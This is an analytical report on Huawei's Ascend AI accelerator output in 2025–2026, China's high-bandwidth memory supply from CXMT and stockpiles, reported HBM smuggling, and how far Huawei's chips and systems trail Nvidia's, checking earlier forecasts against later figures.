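SemiAnalysis's forecast of a fall has not come true. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly twice SemiAnalysis's central estimate for the whole year. The forecast assumed no smuggling, which was probably wrong, so strictly speaking it doesn't apply. But smuggling accounts for only part of the difference. SemiAnalysis had dismissed accelerators with slower memory as unsuitable for leading models or large-scale use, and Huawei then planned for such a chip to make up half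 its output. SemiAnalysis's figure of 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators with Chinese high-bandwidth memory is close to Epoch's later estimate of 240,000, although the two assume different chips.

### Shipments, shortages and prices in 2026

To ship 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, Huawei would have to deliver 928,000 in the second half, 62 percent more than in the first. It may have managed a similar increase in 2025, when IDC's figures imply it shipped just over 300,000 in the first half and about 500,000 in the second. The 2026 increase would be compatible with IDC's market forecast, which expects accelerator shipments in China to grow by 19 percent in 2026, to around 4.8 million. That would put about 2.75 million in the second half, and Huawei would need about a third of them, compared with 28 percent of the market in the first half.

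Epoch's estimate is most likely to be wrong about the 950DT. Xu said in September that the large systems built around it were still in testing and that large-scale supply would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If none of Epoch's 320,000 950DTs reached customers before 2027, shipments in 2026 would be about 1.18 million, which Huawei could reach by shipping only slightly more in the second half than in the first. If Huawei made the 950DTs in 2026 but delivered them in 2027, Epoch's production estimate could still be right even though the forecast of 1.5 million shipments was wrong.

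Huawei's statements about the 950DT are inconsistent. City News Service reports that Wang Tao, another rotating chairman, told the same September conference that the Ascend 950 super-node had "entered large-scale commercial use". Huawei also said that a cluster of 256,000 computing cards was "being deployed and tested". If each card carries one 950DT, that cluster alone would use four-fifths of the units Epoch expects for the year. Either most of the cluster was not yet in place in September, or Epoch's estimate is too low.

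Demand has exceeded supply. Tom's Hardware reported in the spring that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had placed orders, that the price of the 950PR had risen by about 20 percent, and that even 750,000 units would probably not be enough. In September Xu said Huawei could not meet demand in China and was exporting only limited quantities. But the shortage doesn't show how many chips Huawei made, since demand could have exceeded either 700,000 or 1.5 million.

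Xu also claimed that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, though he admitted that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect. According to IDC, Nvidia was still ahead in the first half, when it shipped 678,000 accelerators and Huawei shipped 572,000. But Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44 percent in a year while Huawei's had risen sharply, so his claim may have become true by the time he made it.

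Huawei's revenue is another check on the unit estimates. According to Tom's Hardware, the company expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Dividing those figures by Epoch's unit totals gives about $9,400 per accelerator in 2025 and $8,000 in 2026. The average could fall if the 950PR is priced below the 910C. The 950DT is harder to reconcile with the revenue projection. At the $20,000 each that Epoch assumes, 320,000 of them would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving only about $4,700 for each of the other 1.18 million chips. Huawei based its projection on orders received by the spring, so later orders may have raised the total. Otherwise, the 950DT is cheaper than Epoch assumes, or Huawei expected to sell far fewer of them in 2026.

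## Chinese high-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and since December 2024 American rules have barred them from selling it to China. Chinese companies bought a large stock before the ban. Once that ran out, they would have to smuggle more, design accelerators without HBM, or buy it from a Chinese maker. The main candidate is CXMT. It already earns about a tenth of global revenue from DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*.

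### How manufacturers build an HBM stack

A DRAM factory can convert its production lines to HBM. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, it mainly has to add machines that make vertical connections through the silicon, and more capacity for solder bumps, because HBM wafers have bumps on both sides. The sequence is roughly this:

1. The factory etches deep, narrow holes into a wafer of DRAM dies and fills them with copper. Engineers call these connections through-silicon vias (TSVs).
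2. It glues the wafer to a rigid carrier and grinds away the back until about 50 micrometres of silicon remain.
3. It forms bumps on both faces and cuts the wafer into dies.
4. A bonding machine stacks 8 or 12 dies on a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor, and joins the bumps.
5. After testing, a packaging company mounts the stack beside the compute die.

None of this needs the newest lithography. HBM gets its speed from having a great many data pins, and the stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second is

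$$B = \frac{w\,r}{8}$$

where w is the number of data pins and r is the rate of each pin in gigabits per second. HBM2 has 1,024 pins running at up to 3.2 gigabits per second, which gives 410 gigabytes per second. HBM3E has the same number of pins at up to 9.6, which gives 1,229. HBM4 doubles the number of pins to 2,048.

Each generation of HBM is harder to make because it has faster pins or more of them, and because the stacks get taller. A 12-high HBM3E stack holds 36 gigabytes, compared with 24 for an eight-high stack, but it is harder to cool and has more joints that can fail. If each die had a 97 percent chance of being attached successfully, 78 percent of eight-high stacks would work (0.97⁸) and 69 percent of 12-high stacks (0.97¹²). Even companies that are free to buy foreign HBM have had trouble with heat and yield in 12-high stacks.

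The export controls cover some of the machines for these steps. Epoch AI lists the machines that fill the holes with copper as controlled, but finds only limited restrictions on grinding and none on cutting or temporary gluing. Etching machines from the American company Lam Research are controlled, but those from Tokyo Electron are not. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on the Entity List. As of September 2025, it had not been added.

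### Forecasts for CXMT

In August 2024 the Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes reported that CXMT had started mass-producing HBM2, two years earlier than expected. Tom's Hardware repeated the claim in *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*, but noted that the yields were unknown. Later reports cast doubt on the claim. Patel and colleagues wrote a year later that CXMT had not shipped much HBM, and in November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume.

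Later forecasts were about HBM3 and gave quantities. SemiAnalysis estimated how many wafers a month CXMT would allocate to HBM, and Epoch AI, which uses the estimates in its own model, treats them as rates for the end of each year:

| End of year | Wafers a month for HBM | Share of CXMT's DRAM capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | Not given |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 8.6% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13.1% |
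| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% |

Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), a blog post from May, puts the capacity CXMT is moving to HBM3 at about 60,000 wafers a month, with mass production by the end of 2026. The wafer figure is twice SemiAnalysis's estimate, and the post doesn't explain where it comes from.

Wafer counts are also a poor guide to how much finished memory a company makes while yields are low. In October 2026 Reuters reported that 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. If losses came only from stacking eight dies, a yield of 25 percent would mean that each die was added successfully 84 percent of the time, and 70 percent would mean 96 percent. The gap between the companies at each step may therefore be smaller than the gap in their overall yields, but CXMT would still get about a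 third as many good stacks from the same number of attempts.

Patel and colleagues' forecast about HBM3E has held up better. In September 2025 they thought CXMT would probably be able to make it in 2026. On 31 August 2026 The Information reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities and that Alibaba's chip division T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon were testing it, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. The South Korean companies had begun commercial production in 2024. People familiar with CXMT estimate that it is three to five years behind them, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. A gap of more than two years is plausible because CXMT has so far made only small quantities, and one of Reuters' sources said its HBM3E performed more like SK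 Hynix's HBM3.

### The foreign stockpile

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024 alone, between the announcement of the HBM controls and the compliance deadline. They put Samsung's total at 11.4 million stacks and the total from all suppliers at 13 million. Samsung had spare stock because it had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers. The press had also been predicting the restrictions for months.

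Each Ascend 910C takes eight stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million of them (13 ÷ 8 = 1.625). That is the most Huawei could have made, because other Chinese companies wanted HBM too and some packages fail in assembly. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks and that a fifth of its packages failed. On those assumptions the stockpile shrank as follows:

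| | Million stacks |
|---|---|
| Foreign stacks in China | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share | 10.4 |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each | 1.5 |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs, with eight stacks each | 6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The remaining stockpile would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after losses. Most of it was HBM2E, an older type in 16-gigabyte stacks, which is too slow and too small for Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT.

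Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out sooner, by the end of 2025. Their forecast is roughly consistent with their production estimates. If every Ascend made in 2024 was a 910B, the chips they count for 2024 and 2025 would have needed 9.8 million stacks, including Epoch's allowance for losses. If Huawei had 80 percent of the stockpile, it would have had about 600,000 stacks left. Epoch's remainder is larger mainly because Epoch subtracts only the stacks used in chips made from late 2024 onwards. But both calculations start from the same stockpile of 13 million stacks, so Epoch's work doesn't confirm its size.

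### Did memory become the limit?

SemiAnalysis mainly forecast that memory would determine how many accelerators China could make once the foreign stock ran down. It saw a sign of this in the 2025 trade talks, when Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory* made the forecast look worse than it was by giving the year as 2025. The original forecast was that Huawei could not make a million accelerators in 2026 without foreign HBM.

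Prices in 2026 support the forecast. Reuters reported in September that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese companies had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs delayed their production plans. In November, a Shenzhen broker told The Information that a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000 on the Chinese grey market, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. CXMT's decision to start producing HBM3E with a yield as low as 20 percent also suggests that its customers were desperate for memory.

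Part of the increase came from a worldwide memory shortage in 2026, not from export controls. Borecraft cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by about 60 percent in the second quarter, and SK Hynix told investors that demand was "overwhelming supply". Huawei would have paid more for HBM that year even if it could have bought it legally. But the shortage can hardly explain all of a roughly tenfold increase within a year.

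SemiAnalysis was therefore right about which component would be scarce, even though Huawei's output did not fall as it had predicted.

### Smuggled memory

The American controls contain an exception for HBM already attached to a processor. According to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*, exporters need a licence to send China a separate memory stack with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre. If the stack shares a package with a processor, the licence requirement depends on the processor's performance instead.

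SemiAnalysis alleged in April 2025 that Samsung's distributor CoAsia Electronics was using this exception. It said that CoAsia and a chip design company, Faraday, were supplying China with HBM attached to chips that did not work. By September it believed the trade had stopped, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal.

*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a newer account by The Information. One smuggler runs a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for data centres. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors, and the packages go to Hong Kong declared as processors. From there, couriers carry the packages across the border in suitcases or by car. Workshops on the mainland use heat to loosen the solder, then keep the memory and discard the processors. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp in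 the process.

Whether the first part of this is illegal depends on how officials read the rule. The exception applies only if processing is the package's "dominant function", and TechRadar doubts that anyone could claim that about a package whose value is almost entirely in its memory.

There is fairly good evidence that such smuggling happens, but almost none about its scale. The Information relied on smugglers, Huawei customers and other people who know Huawei's supply chain. It said the full extent was unclear, and TechRadar complained that the report had "no shipment volumes, seizures, company names, or failure-rate figures". Samsung and SK Hynix said they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

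By May 2026, South Korean customs had found about $560 million of trade violations that year, about a third of which involved strategic goods, a category that covers more than HBM, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026). Brokers also sell memory taken from old Nvidia accelerators and surplus stock from cancelled projects, according to the same article, so finding a foreign HBM stack in a Chinese chip doesn't prove that it was smuggled from South Korea.

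Epoch AI's estimate of the volume of smuggled HBM also rests on weak evidence. Epoch infers the volume from unusual rises in CoAsia's and Faraday's revenue, treating the whole excess as sales of smuggled HBM at $15 per gigabyte. A 24-gigabyte stack would then cost $360, which fits the broker's price of a year earlier, but his November price of $4,000 is about $167 per gigabyte. The broker's price includes the margins of several middlemen, so the distributors would have received much less. Still, if their own prices rose steeply during 2026, Epoch has overestimated how much memory they sold. Its estimate of 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM in 2026 would then be too high, unless smugglers also used companies that Epoch did not examine.

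### Huawei's own memory

In September 2025 Huawei announced that it had developed its own HBM for the next Ascend chips. Techzine's *Huawei challenges Nvidia with new AI chip technology* describes two types. HiBL 1.0, intended for the 950PR, holds 128 gigabytes and delivers 1.6 terabytes per second. HiZQ 2.0, intended for the 950DT, holds 144 gigabytes and delivers 4 terabytes per second.

HiBL is probably not HBM in the usual sense. Epoch AI cites its low bandwidth and what appears to be a picture of the 950PR, in which the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies for HBM. Epoch thinks the modules resemble LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that CXMT was already making in quantity when the 950PR went into production, but it also considers a custom CXMT design possible. Tom's Hardware writes that a Huawei card with the 950PR carries 112 gigabytes of HBM, but that may be Huawei's own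 name for the memory. Epoch has the better argument, though a published teardown would be better evidence than a picture.

Slower memory slows a language model much less when it reads a prompt than when it writes an answer. When the model reads a prompt, a stage called prefill, it can process all the tokens (pieces of words) together, so the chip fetches each weight from memory once and uses it for every token. When the model writes, a stage called decode, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights again for each.

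A hypothetical model shows the difference. Suppose it uses 100 billion weights for every token, each stored in one byte. Each token then needs about 200 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. Both versions of the Ascend 950 have the same compute dies, which can perform about 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second. At full efficiency, one chip serving one user would perform as follows:

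| | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fetch all the weights once | 0.063 seconds | 0.025 seconds |
| Time for the arithmetic of a 2,000-token prompt | 0.4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Tokens written per second | 16 | 40 |

The two chips process the prompt equally fast because the arithmetic takes much longer than fetching the weights. When they generate text, the arithmetic for each token takes only 0.0002 seconds, so they spend nearly all their time waiting for memory, and the 950DT is 2.5 times as fast as the other chip.

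A company can reduce the waiting by serving many users at once, because the chip can use one fetch of the weights to generate a token for each of them. In this example, the 950PR would need to serve about 310 users at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy, and the 950DT about 125. In practice both would need more, because each chip also has to fetch a separate record of each user's conversation for every token.

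Huawei could therefore save its scarce HBM for the 950DT and sell the 950PR for processing prompts. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell also lacks HBM and has about the same arithmetic rate and bandwidth as the 950PR, so sanctions are not the only reason to make such a chip. But SemiAnalysis had some reason to dismiss slower memory for the most advanced models. Developers train these partly by reinforcement learning, which requires the model to generate huge numbers of answers and learn from their scores, and the 950PR is bad at generating text.

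### Chinese HBM in November 2026

By November 2026 CXMT's HBM3E was still in trial production. According to Reuters, CXMT expected to begin limited production by the end of the year and planned to expand in 2027. It was also building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM. The plant would cost at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion), and CXMT hoped to finish it by the end of 2026. Since February 2024 XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan, had been building an HBM line for 3,000 wafers a month, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that it had produced anything.

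The prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing in July includes no HBM project. That doesn't rule one out, because CXMT would invite American sanctions by telling investors that it was making AI memory for Huawei. CXMT also has a commercial reason to move slowly on HBM, because every wafer it moves to HBM is one it can't sell as ordinary DRAM, and its main business had a gross margin of about 85 percent in the first half of 2026. Huawei has not disclosed who makes its HiBL or HiZQ memory.

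Epoch AI's model assumes much more Chinese HBM than anyone has confirmed. In its median estimate, CXMT and XMC supply enough HBM in 2026 for 240,000 950DT chips, using a 96-gigabyte version with four stacks. That requires 960,000 working stacks, or 1.2 million if a fifth of the packages fail. This is less than SemiAnalysis's forecast of about 2 million Chinese stacks for 2026. Epoch allows five months between the start of a wafer and a finished accelerator, and assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of the year. Together these assumptions reduce its estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

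Even so, 240,000 looks too high. With a five-month delay, the memory for chips finished in 2026 must come from wafers started by about July, before the first reports of even small quantities of HBM3E. That leaves HBM3, which CXMT has sent to Huawei as samples. But each of the 950DT's four stacks must deliver 1 terabyte per second. With the usual 1,024 pins, each pin would need to run at 7.8 gigabits per second, and the HBM3 standard allows at most 6.4. Huawei may have avoided this by giving its own memory more pins. Otherwise, CXMT would have needed to make something close to HBM3E in volume months before anyone reported it.

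The 950DT is in use outside Huawei's laboratories. A cluster built with the chip for about $150 million began operating in southern China in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* puts the price of a 950DT at about $37,000, so the cluster can hold at most about 4,000. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 in Inner Mongolia, and that Huawei has raised the chip's price by 60 percent because of a component shortage. Neither the cluster nor the plan shows where the chip's memory comes from, but a teardown of several 950DTs would.

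Huawei's plans for its next chip suggest that it doesn't expect to have enough Chinese HBM soon. According to The Information, Huawei has told some customers that the Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves.

Huawei is also working on a different kind of HBM, which it will present at a chip conference in San Francisco on 16 February 2027. unwire.hk's *華為將發表客製化 HBM 論文 數據接腳是 HBM4 標準兩倍* (2026) describes a design with 4,096 data pins, twice as many as HBM4. The design joins five wafers by hybrid bonding, the same method that joins the two dies in LogicFolding. Each pin would need to run at only 2.4 gigabits per second to match the bandwidth of an HBM3E stack, which could suit a manufacturer whose DRAM is slower than its rivals'. But a factory that bonds whole wafers can't leave out the bad dies.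 If 90 percent of the dies on each wafer work, only 59 percent of five-layer stacks would, even with perfect bonding. Huawei has not disclosed the speed, capacity or yield. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) says it is unclear how close the design is to commercial production.

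## How far Huawei's accelerators trail Nvidia's

In June 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that China was perhaps "three to six months" behind in AI. The White House later said he had meant AI models, and that Chinese AI chips were one to two years behind American ones, according to techpartner.news' *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*. That September Nvidia's Jensen Huang put China's lag in chips at "a few nanoseconds". In 2026 Epoch AI estimated it at three to four years.

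### Claims of near parity in 2025

Sacks also said in a Bloomberg interview that China was at most two years behind in chip design, The Japan Times reported. A chip's speed also depends on its manufacturing process, and a good designer may have to use an old one. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire (2025) counts Huawei's 910B and 910C among the most powerful chips ever made at 7 nm, a node Nvidia last used for its A100 of 2020. Sacks's estimate may therefore have been fair for design alone.

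The White House's statement about chips gave too short a lag. Huawei's system of 384 910Cs performs up to 300 PFLOPS (one PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second) at 16-bit precision, or about 0.78 per chip. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, performs 0.99 at the same precision. Huawei's best chip of 2025 was therefore slower than a three-year-old Nvidia chip. McGuire reports a larger gap in use, with DeepSeek's researchers getting about 60 percent of the H100's performance from the 910C, compared with the 79 percent its specifications imply.

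Huang made his remark on a podcast on 26 September 2025, while calling on Washington to ease its export restrictions (TMTPost, *China’s Chip Industry Only ‘A Few Nanoseconds’ Behind U.S., Says Nvidia CEO*, 2025). In November, after failing to get permission to sell Blackwell chips to China, he said that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI" (Combs, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington*, 2025). He named no chip or measure, so the remark can't be scored numerically. If he meant that Chinese chips were almost as good as Nvidia's, the 910C shows he was wrong.

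Huawei's leaders claimed less for their chips than Huang did. Founder Ren Zhengfei acknowledged a lag in a June 2025 interview with Chinese state media, according to Swarajya (2025). In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech at Huawei's annual conference that September, Eric Xu (2025) repeated his view that mainland China would "lag behind in semiconductor manufacturing process nodes for a relatively long time".

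### Arithmetic, memory and price

A chip does more operations per second on shorter numbers, so two chips' rates are comparable only at the same precision. The 910C has no fast mode below 16 bits, the H100 has none below 8, and the newer chips go down to 4. Most figures below come from Epoch AI. The 910C's rate is the total for a 384-chip system divided by 384, and the H100's bandwidth is Nvidia's own specification. Only the prices of the 950DT and the B300 can usefully be compared.

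| Chip | Available | Peak rate, PFLOPS | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.78 (16-bit) | 3.2 | – |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 0.99 (16-bit), 1.98 (8-bit) | 3.35 | – |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 (8-bit), 2 (4-bit) | 4 | $20,000 (Epoch's assumption) |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 (4-bit) | 8 | About $40,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 35 (4-bit) | 22 | – |

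The 950DT arrived four years after the H100 but has half its arithmetic rate at 8-bit precision. Its memory is about a fifth faster than the H100's. At 4-bit precision the two chips are about equal, because the H100 processes 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT at arithmetic but only twice as fast at reading memory.

At Epoch's assumed price of $20,000, the 950DT matches the B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. At the $37,000 that Tom's Hardware has reported for a 950DT, the B300 would provide about 6.2 times as much arithmetic and 1.9 times as much bandwidth per dollar. Chinese companies can't legally import the B300, so they may buy the 950DT even at the higher price.

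A performance ratio can also be converted into years if the leader improves at a steady rate:

$$t = T \log_2 R$$

The lag is roughly the number of doublings in performance that separate the two chips, multiplied by the time the leader takes to double. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that from the mid-2000s to 2025, the 16-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's best chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years. At those rates, the B300's 6.75-fold advantage in arithmetic amounts to a lag of 3.9 years, and its twofold advantage in bandwidth to 3.3 or 3.4. The lags are similar despite the different ratios, and both support Epoch's estimate of three to four years.

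The conversion of the arithmetic ratio into a lag is rough, because it applies a trend for 16-bit numbers to a ratio for 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's rates appear to have grown much faster when each generation is measured at its shortest format, and under a faster trend the same ratio would mean a shorter lag. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider that measure of progress misleading, because shorter numbers are less useful for many tasks and formats can't keep shrinking.

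Another way to measure the lag is to find when Nvidia first sold a chip as good as Huawei's. In 8-bit arithmetic, Huawei's 950DT of late 2026 is slower than Nvidia's H100 of 2022, so the lag is more than four years. In bandwidth, the 950DT falls between the H100 and the H200, which Nvidia began shipping in 2024, so the lag is between two and four years. Even the bandwidth lag is at or above the top of the White House's range of one to two years, which described the chips of 2025.

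### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei made its own unusually precise forecasts at the September 2025 conference, where Xu gave dates and specifications for chips up to 2028. A year later the company moved several of the dates forward.

| Product | Date given in September 2025 | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | In mass production since March 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | First clusters running; large-scale supply expected around the turn of the year |
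| Atlas 950 system with up to 8,192 chips | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Huawei has shown a version with 1,024 |
| Ascend 960DT | Fourth quarter of 2027, for the whole 960 series | Moved to the first quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR | Fourth quarter of 2027, for the whole 960 series | Moved to the third quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | 2028 |

The March date for the 950PR comes from a Financial Times report relayed in Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* (2026). Huawei has so far been fairly accurate about when its chips would appear, but the roadmap gave no production volumes, so Huawei could meet every date while delivering few chips. That matters most for the 960DT, which will reportedly depend mainly on foreign memory.

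McGuire noticed that Huawei's roadmap began with a step backwards in total processing performance (TPP), which the export rules define as processing rate multiplied by bit length. The 950 scores 8,000, compared with about 12,500 for the 910C. McGuire took this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most of the dies in Huawei's earlier chips. But the 950's dies are 40 percent smaller, so its TPP per square millimetre is about 6 percent higher than the 910C's. Huawei used less silicon in each chip, which fits Epoch's explanation that it chose small dies to improve yield. The 950 is also 2.6 times as fast as the 910C for tasks that can use 4-bit numbers.

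### The 17-fold gap forecast for 2027

McGuire forecast in December 2025 that Nvidia's best chip would go from about 5 times as powerful as Huawei's best to 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Epoch forecasts an increase from 6.75 times to 17.5 times. The two forecasts probably compare different chips, so their similar figures may not confirm each other.

Epoch's figure matches the ratio of Rubin's 35 PFLOPS to the 950's 2 PFLOPS. McGuire compares chips by TPP, and by that measure the 910C would remain Huawei's best chip until the 960 arrived. Nvidia quotes 50 PFLOPS for Rubin when it runs models at 4-bit precision, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026). That gives Rubin a TPP of 200,000, or 16 times the 910C's, which is close to McGuire's figure.

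In both cases the Huawei chip is one that the 960DT should replace early in 2027. Using Epoch's figures for Rubin and the specifications that Huawei gave in September 2026, Nvidia's advantage would be:

| Rubin compared with | Huawei chip due | 4-bit arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 17.5 times | 5.5 times |
| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | 8.8 times | 2.3 times |
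| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 4.4 times | 9.2 times |

If both companies keep to their schedules, the 17.5-fold gap will last only a few months before narrowing to about ninefold, which is still wider than the 6.75-fold gap between the B300 and the 950. The forecast that Huawei would fall further behind in 2027 is therefore likely to be right for its general-purpose training chip, but the predicted increase in the gap looks too large.

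Huawei has doubled the 960PR's planned 4-bit rate to 8 PFLOPS, the rate it had previously announced for the 970. Epoch expected the 970, in late 2028, to be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. On 4-bit arithmetic, the 960PR should come close more than a year earlier, less than three years after the B200. But its bandwidth is only 2.4 TB/s, compared with 8 TB/s for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so it will mostly be useful for reading prompts rather than writing answers. Because the 960PR is designed for running models, Nvidia's 50 PFLOPS is the fairer comparison, which puts Nvidia ahead by a factor of 6.3 rather than 4.4.

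Huawei would catch up faster in memory bandwidth. The 960DT's 9.6 TB/s would exceed Blackwell's 8 TB/s a little more than two years after the B200 arrived. But if most of that memory comes from Samsung and SK Hynix, the shorter lag will be weak evidence of how far Chinese memory makers have progressed.

The gap may not widen steadily after 2027 either. Nvidia has reportedly delayed Rubin Ultra to 2028, and Epoch's median estimate of its performance is 38 PFLOPS, barely more than Rubin's. That would be less than five times the 8 PFLOPS planned for the 970. Epoch expects Nvidia's next generation, Feynman, to start shipping in 2028 as well, with two layers of 1.6 nm logic. The gap will therefore widen or narrow that year depending on whether Feynman or the 970 arrives first.

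### Connecting more chips

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. According to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*, Xu said this lets the company compete with Nvidia on whole systems. These systems can be compared by the size of their scale-up domain, the group of chips that share a company's fastest network. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips, and its planned Atlas 950 SuperPoD would connect up to 8,192 of its 950DT chips. Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one rack.

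| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 with B300s | Atlas 950, full size | NVL72 with Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 8,192 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 160 | 1 |
| Peak rate, PFLOPS | 300 (16-bit) | 972 (4-bit) | 16,000 (4-bit) | 2,520 (4-bit) |
| Total memory bandwidth, TB/s | 1,200 | 580 | 33,000 | 1,600 |
| Network bandwidth per chip, TB/s each way | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The CloudMatrix has 23 percent more total processing performance (TPP) than an NVL72 with B300s, and twice the memory bandwidth. But on tasks that can use 4-bit numbers, the Nvidia rack does arithmetic more than three times as fast. Huawei needs more than five times as many chips to reach this performance, plus optical cables and switches that take up space, use power and can fail.

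Xu claimed that the Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's next system and 6.7 times as much computing power. At the time, Nvidia called that system NVL144, because it counted dies, but later renamed it NVL72. The Atlas 950 would therefore have 114 times as many packaged chips as the Nvidia rack, and each Huawei chip would have one-seventeenth the computing power of an Nvidia chip. This gap, calculated from Huawei's own figures, is roughly the one that McGuire and Epoch describe.

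The network determines how much of the total a customer can use. When developers split a model across many chips, the chips have to exchange intermediate results, and they sit idle if the exchange is slow. In an NVL72, every GPU can send data to any other at full speed at the same time, and sending 10 gigabytes takes about 11 milliseconds. Between Nvidia racks, each chip has only 0.1 TB/s of bandwidth, so the same transfer takes 100 milliseconds. In the CloudMatrix it takes 25 milliseconds, but all 384 chips can exchange data at that speed at the same time. This gives the CloudMatrix an advantage for work that has to be spread over more than 72 chips, although Nvidia's stronger chips reduce that advantage because more of the work fits inside one rack.

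Huawei can't build a non-blocking network for 8,192 chips. Epoch describes a hierarchy in which 64 chips share a rack, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches connects eight pods. The 1 TB/s figure is the rate at which each chip can send data into the network. If the links between pods could carry only a quarter of that traffic at once, chips exchanging data with other pods would get 0.25 TB/s each. Huawei hasn't published measurements of the actual rate between pods.

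Some models, such as mixture-of-experts models, suit this design better than others. They contain many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Developers can spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip stores and runs fewer of them and the model has more total memory bandwidth. The messages between chips are small, so the capacity of a single link matters less. Good software can also keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch accepts that Huawei could narrow the gap in actual use this way, but doesn't think the published evidence shows that Huawei has closed it.

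In July 2026 Huawei exhibited an Atlas 950 with 1,024 accelerator cards, and Tom's Hardware found no 8,192-chip version on Huawei's website. Because 1,024 chips make up a single pod, the exhibit didn't test the switches between pods, which are the most doubtful part of the design. The Greek outlet Reporter.gr reported that some data centre operators consider the communication and software problems hard to overcome. Nvidia had manufacturing trouble even with its 72-chip racks.

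A larger system also uses more of a limited supply of chips. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026 would fill 39 full-size Atlas 950s. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire accepted that a company can combine large numbers of weaker chips "to a point", but argued that the important figure is quality multiplied by quantity.

### Huawei's share of computing power

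McGuire's December 2025 analysis estimated that product in a median case and a deliberately generous one. Huawei's output fell relative to Nvidia's in both.

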